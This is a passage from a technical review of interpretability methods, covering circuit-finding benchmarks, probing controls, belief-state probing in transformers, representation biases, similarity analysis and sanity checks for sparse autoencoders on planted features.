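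The agreement between swapping and mean ablation is weaker support than it seems, because training had already made the networks insensitive to swaps of components outside the circuit. If such a component hardly varies between inputs, its mean is almost the same as its value on any input, so mean ablation was nearly certain to leave the output unchanged too.

A harder test is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. When the ablated values were replaced with their means, the 14 classification networks gave the same answers as before in 63 to 100% of cases, with a median of about 90%. The two networks that output numbers did worse. The one that compares opening and closing tokens gave the same answers in 53% of cases, and the one that computes the fraction of "x" did so in 0%.

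Gupta and colleagues attribute the poor numerical results partly to their strict criterion, which counts any change of 0.05 or more as an error, and partly to the unnatural state that so many simultaneous ablations create. For the fraction of "x", 84% of the outputs were within 0.25 of the original, but the correct answer is always between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is a quarter of the range. Either the outside components jointly do something that single swaps didn't reveal, as in the majority-vote example, or many small disturbances add up. Either way, the declared circuit doesn't reproduce this network's behaviour under mean ablation, so a method that recovered it perfectly would still get a low faithfulness score.

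The way the networks were made also favours some methods. ACDC usually tests an edge by replacing its activation with one from another input, and SIIT does something similar during training. The training makes the output depend on such swaps inside the circuit but not outside it, which gives a search based on swaps an unusually clear signal. The same training may have produced the small gradients that Gupta and colleagues blame for the poor results of EAP and SP. ACDC's lead on these networks therefore doesn't show that it would lead on networks trained in the ordinary way. Similar caution applies to Geng and colleagues' finding that swap-based faithfulness scores were more reliable than zero-based ones on ten InterpBench networks.

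### Scoring methods without a known circuit

No such declared circuit exists for an ordinary language model. The MIB benchmark therefore scores methods by faithfulness, which is 1 for the full network. As Tan and colleagues describe the procedure, each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the benchmark computes two areas from the ten points:

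$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk .$$

Higher is better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and lower is better for the circuit–model distance (CMD). The two can disagree because a circuit may outperform the full network by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely. Its faithfulness then exceeds 1, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

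Both scores depend on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so their own software reports several checks. The range of circuit sizes matters too. On a linear scale, circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the area, although most true circuits in InterpBench are probably in that range.

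Because InterpBench networks have declared circuits, they can be used to test whether methods with good faithfulness scores also find the right edges. Tan and colleagues measured both on their 16 held-out networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did well on both, with mean faithfulness scores (CPR) of 0.956 and 0.945. Edgewise SP had the second-highest CPR, 0.952, but one of the lowest AUROCs when all thresholds were counted. Plain EAP had a CPR of only 0.831 but found more of the true edges than edgewise SP, with a median recall of 0.586 compared with 0.473. This is expected because SP directly searches for circuits that preserve the output, and a circuit can do that without containing the edges the network was trained to use.

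## Networks trained on data with known hidden variables

Gupta and colleagues controlled the training objective, so they could push a network towards a circuit they had written. Researchers more often control only the data, or collect inputs with labels they know to be correct, and then train a network normally. They can measure exactly how well a probe recovers a variable, but they don't know what the network does with it.

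### Random labels and useless properties

A control task uses random labels to gauge how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, an early language model, on the task of labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

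| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP memorised nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo distinguishes words by part of speech. Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective.

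Ranking ELMo's first two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. They also tested recurrent layers with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on these reached 96.3% accuracy, 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 10.8 points lower.

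The control also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a rather trivial task, because the best solution is a lookup table that returns the training tag for each known word and the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the same probes were run on a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify a word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

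Later researchers have adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's hidden states. A probe could do well just by learning which positions in the text have the highest success rates, so the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

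Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network needs the variables that probes can read from it. They made a variable useless for the network's task and checked whether probes still found it. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense (69,652 of 392,702). They trained a comparison network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

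A probe for tense, where guessing gives 50%, was 82.8% accurate on one type of network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on a counterpart trained on mixed tenses. Results were similar for other networks and for probes of whether the subject or object was singular. Much of the information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network of the same type trained on the full data. Even then, making tense useless by training only on the past tense hardly changed the probe's accuracy, which was 63.1%, compared with 63.8% for mixed tenses.

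Ravichander and colleagues also ran an experiment without real language. They trained a network to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random place after the first letter. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it, which makes sense because training does little to remove harmless information from a network with spare capacity.

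### Exact beliefs about a hidden state

Tense and part of speech are labels that people assign to text. A *hidden Markov model* gives an exact answer for every input because it generates the data. It moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $E_{iv}$ the probability that state $i$ produces symbol $v$. An observer who sees only the symbols can compute the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities, the *belief* $b$, contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. After symbol $v$ appears, the belief about the next state is

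$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, E_{iv}\, T_{ij}}{\sum_i b_i\, E_{iv}} .$$

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in, given its past outputs, form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the exact beliefs reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs left out of the regression. It collapsed to a point when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

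In Mess3, the correct probabilities for the next symbol determine the belief, so any network that predicts well must carry this information near its output. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process in which several of the 36 possible beliefs imply the same prediction. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$), although the regression needed the activations of all layers together. This is good evidence that the activations distinguish between beliefs even when predicting the next symbol doesn't require it. It doesn't show how much of the match is due to the regression itself, or whether the network uses the information the regression finds.

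### Markovian Circuit Tracing

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, took up both questions with a model that has four hidden states and six symbols. The first three states usually persist, with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7 of staying the same from one step to the next, while the fourth is equally likely to lead to any of the four. He kept the transition matrix $T$ fixed and varied how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The first state produces its commonest symbol 78% of the time at the easy level, 45% at the medium level and 24% at the hard level. He trained five small two-layer transformers at each level, 15 in all, until their prediction error came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's. (A nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

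This tolerance is too loose at the hard level. The published matrices imply that even a predictor given the exact hidden state would gain only about 0.019 nats per symbol over one that always predicts the overall symbol frequencies. A network that ignored the context would have passed, and the hard networks, which averaged 0.0190 nats above the ideal, did no better than such a network. At the medium level, using the previous symbol alone improves prediction by about 0.04 nats, so those networks must have used the context.

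Linear probes read the exact beliefs well at every level. But an identical transformer with random weights did about as well, and so did a regression that saw only the last four symbols. Errors here are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from the exact belief:

| Level | $R^2$, trained | Error, trained | Error, untrained | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
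| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

A likely explanation is that the belief depends mostly on the last few symbols. Attention heads with random weights still pass on a mixture of earlier symbols, and the regression can recover the belief from that mixture. An $R^2$ of 0.925 is therefore not evidence that the network learned to track beliefs during training.

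Abdullah X next tested whether the activations move between distinct states the way the hidden process does. He sorted activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state using labelled data, and counted how often one cluster followed another in new sequences. These counts gave an estimated transition matrix, which he scored by its average KL divergence from $T$. Perfect recovery scores 0, and a matrix with 0.25 in every entry scores about 0.37.

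| Level | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

At the easy level, an untrained control added in a revision showed that training contributed almost nothing to the result. The original analysis had compared the result only with shuffled and random controls, which made it look impressive. At the medium level, the trained network beat the untrained one for all five random seeds, by 0.049 on average. At the hard level, no method worked, but those networks may not have learned anything that a method could find.

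Recovery showed the same decline from easy to hard with a second transition matrix, though that test had no untrained control. Rewriting the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, did not improve recovery at any level.

Two patching experiments accompanied these measurements. One replaced the activation at a position with that of a donor sequence, taken either from the same cluster or from a different one, and measured how far the prediction moved. The other replaced the activation with the centre of a cluster and compared the prediction with the symbol probabilities of the hidden state that the cluster stood for. All figures are KL divergences:

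| Level | Same-cluster donor | Different-cluster donor | No replacement | Right centre | Wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

At the easy and medium levels, the clusters clearly affect the output. The right centre brought the prediction much closer to its target, and the wrong one moved it slightly further away. At the hard level, the choice of centre made almost no difference.

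These experiments are less demanding than they appear. If the layers are numbered in the usual way, the activations come from after the second layer, which is the last, so the whole vector at a position determines the prediction there. Swapping in a donor's vector therefore gives the network the donor's prediction. The results show that each cluster groups contexts with similar predictions, which could happen even if the activations varied smoothly and the network had no distinct states. Abdullah X likewise concludes that the benchmark does not support literal discrete states. The medium level gives the best evidence of learned structure because its clusters both beat the untrained control and predict the effects of patching.

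### Two features that a network computes equally well

In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, a useless variable was easy to find. The opposite also happens, and a variable that the output depends on can be hard to see. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small MLP on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd:

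$$f_{\text{easy}} = x_1, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5) \bmod 2 .$$

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned to compute an easy feature and a hard one perfectly, including on new inputs. Both features have the same role in the network's last hidden layer, since each output is a linear readout of that layer. The researchers measured each feature's strength as the share of the layer's variance that a regression on the feature explains, which was over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

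Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can compute "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these produce different activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to any pattern of its four inputs.

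In MLPs, common features also took up more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. The researchers found similar biases towards simple features in transformers and image networks. In transformers, features reported earlier in the output sequence also generally took up more variance. The bias was reversed in some image networks with shortcut connections between layers, which represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour even though they learned colour first.

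The hard feature's small share of the variance doesn't mean that the network uses it less. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activation patterns for a feature's presence and absence, and added or subtracted multiples of it from the network's activations. Changes along the easy feature's direction could flip every easy answer without changing any hard one. The reverse also held, though extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction affected easy answers too. Flipping the hard answers took a smaller change, as expected for a feature with less variance.

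### Principal components and similarity analysis

Many standard analyses, most clearly principal component analysis, treat variance as a sign of importance. A plot of the MLP's first two components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only these two components of the activations, the network still predicted the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. An analyst who looked only at the plot would conclude that the network just copies one input.

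*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists often use to compare artificial networks with brains, has the same bias. The researcher computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances.

Suppose a network represents an easy feature $e$ and a hard feature $h$, each $+1$ or $-1$, as the pair of activations $(\sqrt{10}\,e,\; h)$. The easy feature then has ten times the variance of the hard one, roughly the ratio in the MLP. The squared distance between two inputs is 40 if they differ in $e$, plus 4 if they differ in $h$. Over random pairs of inputs, its correlation with the distances in a network that computes only $e$ is

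$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{40^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.995 ,$$

and with those in a network that computes only $h$ it is about 0.10. RSA would rate the first network as almost identical to one that does half its job.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same distortion in trained networks. Two networks that both computed a pair of hard features appeared less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance, which ignores the lengths of the activation vectors, gave much the same result.

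Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how loose the link between activations and function can be. They study linear networks of the form $y = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged. With the inputs as the columns of $X$, however, the table of similarities between hidden activations changes from

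$$X^{\mathsf T} W_1^{\mathsf T} W_1 X \quad\text{to}\quad X^{\mathsf T} W_1^{\mathsf T} Q^{\mathsf T} Q\, W_1 X .$$

The freedom is so great that Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden activations of a working network in the shape of an elephant. Most of this freedom disappears if the network must also be as robust as possible to noise in its weights. The similarity table is then unique and reflects the task. They think a preference for robust solutions may explain why separately trained networks often resemble one another. If so, RSA would be more trustworthy in practice than the general proof implies.

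Networks can also score as highly similar despite being organised differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained 20 ordinary networks to recognise handwritten digits and 20 with an extra penalty that pushed hidden units to specialise in single digits. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. RSA scored the specialised networks 0.961 when compared with the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones 0.958 when compared with each other, an insignificant difference. The researchers' own measure of how units' responses are arranged fell from 0.958 to 0.502, but a drop was almost inevitable because the penalty altered exactly that arrangement. Independent measures also showed differences, though smaller ones. The specialised networks had more class-specific pathways and classified slightly fewer heavily blurred images correctly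 (28.2% against 31.8%).

### Computing on encrypted variables

The hard feature was weak but still readable to someone who knew what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption* to argue that a system can compute with variables that have no readable format at all. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result stays encrypted, but decrypting it would give the result of the same step on the unencrypted data.

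A very limited scheme is enough to illustrate this. Write $x \oplus k$ for the operation that gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Encrypt each secret bit $x$ with a random key bit $k$ as $c = x \oplus k$. For two secret bits,

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus (k_1 \oplus k_2),$$

so a machine that sees only $c_1$ and $c_2$ can compute the encrypted form of $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Whatever $x$ is, $c$ equals 1 half the time, so a probe on $c$ does no better than chance. Even a linear probe that sees both $c$ and $k$ can get at most three of their four combinations right, although together they determine $x$ exactly. Full schemes extend this to arbitrary computations.

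The argument from homomorphic encryption shows only a possibility. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push networks towards simpler formats. The argument still limits what a failed probe can show. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, but this is true only if the probe could have read the variable in whatever format the network uses.

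### Features that a truth probe reads

Researchers can't know the hidden variables behind ordinary text, but they can give a large language model statements whose truth they know. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B while the model is instructed to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then ranked them again by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

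They then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how many of the model's answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
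| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features closest to the probe's weights shifted the probe's reading over three times as much as the features high in both rankings did, but changed only half as many answers. The probe's weights were therefore a poor guide to which features drive the model's answers.

The probe was still informative, since removing its whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. The set in the top row was chosen by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and how strongly the feature fires, without using the model's output. Removing that set changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. The mistake is to rank features by weights alone, which Haufe and colleagues had already warned against for brain decoders.

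Removing these features made the model more likely to answer "False", whatever the facts. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. It would therefore also be a mistake to call the features a mechanism for lying. The study covers one model and mainly one layer, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

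### Decoding together with intervention

Lampinen and colleagues still consider decoding useful. They count a pattern of activity as a representation of a variable if researchers can reliably decode the variable from it and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. The easy and hard features of their MLP both meet this standard, despite the tenfold difference in variance.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) applied a similar standard to the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3. They fitted linear probes for the beliefs, moved the activations along the directions the probes found, and checked whether the predictions changed as the new belief required. They compared ordinary regression, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds directions by directly optimising the effect of the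 intervention.

| Method | Error in decoded belief | Error after intervention | Variance along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The ordinary probe decoded beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its directions were almost useless for changing the output. In terms of the principal components of the activations, a probe's weight on one component is

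$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty, which is zero for ordinary regression. Take one component with variance 5 and covariance 1, and another with variance 0.00001 and covariance 0.0001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.2 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that barely varies. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become about 0.2 and 0.01, and the component with the large variance dominates.

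The same happened in Llama-2-7B, a language model, with people's birth years. Emneby and colleagues copied the activation along a probe's direction from one person's name to another's and measured the squared error in the decade the model then predicted. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary probe, the same as with no intervention, but 7.1 with ridge regression and 6.4 with DAS.

These results are good evidence for using regularised probes, but the comparison somewhat favours ridge regression. The researchers tried many penalties and reported the one whose interventions worked best, which requires knowing what the output should be after an intervention. Their advice would also fail for a feature that the network uses but represents with very little variance, because the penalty suppresses such directions along with the spurious ones.

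*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports both probing and intervention results for pretrained language models that read sequences from hidden Markov models. It decodes an algorithm's internal quantities from an eight-dimensional subspace of the activations, then patches the same subspace from one sequence into another. The probe's $R^2$ and the interchange intervention accuracy therefore describe the same part of the activations.

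Even when the two are combined successfully, they only confirm a variable that the researcher thought to test. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people usually choose what to intervene on with the help of regression, principal components or clustering, so the biases of those methods affect the choice. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other contributions and make one mechanism look like the only one. In the MLP, someone who had found only the easy feature could discover that they had missed something by checking every output, because changes along the easy direction don't affect the hard answers. That check is simple for a network with two outputs, but a language model has too many behaviours to list.

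## Artificial activations with planted features

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a language model's activations into features, but nobody knows whether the model uses those features. Other researchers have therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by mixing feature directions they have chosen. They train an SAE on these activations and count how many of the chosen directions it finds.

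### Training from activations alone

An SAE's encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the *latents*, and its decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each latent has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of a few directions. In the classic version $\sigma$ is the ReLU, and training minimises

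$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

where the first term penalises errors and the second penalises active latents.

Newer architectures enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so the number per input can vary around $k$. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, using only its first few latents, then increasingly large groups, which pushes general features into the earliest latents.

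An SAE's training loss does not depend on how the network later uses the activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that SAEs are therefore likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Its example is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately.

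An SAE could fail to learn the planted features here. Suppose "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square". An SAE with one latent for each direction activates two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. An SAE with one latent for each of the four objects activates only one, at strength $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training favors the second because its penalty is lower, even though it has no latent for "blue".

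Tests with planted features can't detect this kind of error, because no later layer takes the artificial activations as input. Recovering a direction therefore doesn't show that any network would use it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat recovering features and identifying the model's computations as separate claims that need separate evidence. Failure in these tests is more informative than success, because the activations are exactly what SAEs assume them to be, sparse sums of directions.

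### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the truth, and compared every planted direction with the nearest latent direction.

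When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

The second setting was more realistic, with some features far more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

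The percentages are low partly because most of the features were rare. The firing probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that misses the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy, so explained variance is a poor guide to recovery. Rarity can't explain the failures in the first setting, where every feature was equally common.

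TopK's success may depend on knowing how many features are active, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

An SAE can also find the right subspace but divide it into different features from the ones planted. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, planted features that together spanned only a few dimensions. SAEs recovered the subspace, but their individual latents didn't line up with the planted features. The researchers saw something similar in 96 SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Most features recurred in nearly every run. A smaller group recurred in almost none, but these unstable features lay in much the same subspace across runs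 and contributed little to reconstruction. Barez and colleagues note that in other models and SAEs, often fewer than half of the features recur.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Features in language depend on one another, so the benchmark arranges 10,880 of its planted features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one child of the same parent can fire at once. The benchmark also adds weaker correlations across features and makes some features much more common than others. On average, 34 features are active at once.

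The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use two measures of quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a latent's precision and recall as a detector for the feature it matches best.

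Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout can detect these features almost perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and how people train them. But part of the shortfall comes from the test's design, because an SAE with a quarter as many latents as there are features can reduce its error by mixing several features into one latent.

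Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on MCC and F1. They have no separate encoder. They pick the decoder direction closest to the activation, subtract that component, and repeat the process on the remainder $r$. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the remainder and the chosen direction at step $t$, then

$$\lVert r_{t+1} \rVert^2 = (1 - \cos^2\theta_t)\,\lVert r_t \rVert^2 .$$

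At each step, Matching Pursuit can reduce the unexplained part of an activation using any direction close to it, whether or not that direction is a true feature. If the best cosine is 0.2 at every step, 36% of the squared length remains unexplained after 25 steps. At 0.3, only 9% remains. Close matches are more common when many directions share few dimensions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 scores fell.

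SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a lower-bound test, by the same reasoning that makes compiled networks a minimum bar. That reasoning holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations in other ways. The overlap between features matches the paper's estimate for a billion features in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but the paper acknowledges that nobody knows the right settings. Korznikov and colleagues use a more crowded setting, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. A typical direction in their data has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. They say a more realistic setting would only be harder, but it could be easier if the features overlapped less.

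Rankings of architectures aren't settled either. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, using their own training settings. At 20 active latents, TopK came first with an average best cosine of 0.644, and Matryoshka came last with 0.309. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK. TopK improved to 0.825 with 100 active latents, far above the true average of 34, so an overly large $k$ doesn't always hurt.

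### Whether the usual scores track quality

On a real model, researchers can't compute MCC or F1, so they rely on indirect scores, many of them collected in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025). Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of these scores on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench data, where the true quality is available:

- *Sparse probing* measures how accurately a probe can detect a concept from only a few latents.
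- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that the probe for that class suffers more than the others.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two attributes always occur together, then measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted attribute are removed.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with MCC, where 1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC. The number of latents is how many the probe may use or how many the experimenter removes.

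| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Even at its best setting, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP tracked MCC better on rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to learn than on the features they were expected to learn. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores, when measured by removing 500 latents, fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either metric.

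Sparse probing is more reliable, but its scores are often too close to the maximum to separate SAEs of different quality. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features exceeded 99% for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't check two other popular scores this way. *Automated interpretation* uses a language model to describe a latent from the texts that activate it most, then tests whether the description predicts which other texts activate it. This doesn't work for planted features because they have no meaning to describe. *RAVEL* tests causal editing by, for example, replacing latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to change the country the model names without changing the language it names. This test needs a language model that has learned facts about the cities.

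### Random directions on real models

Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. One version had random decoder directions that never changed, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

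| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretation, and the version that stayed near its random start scored 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs.

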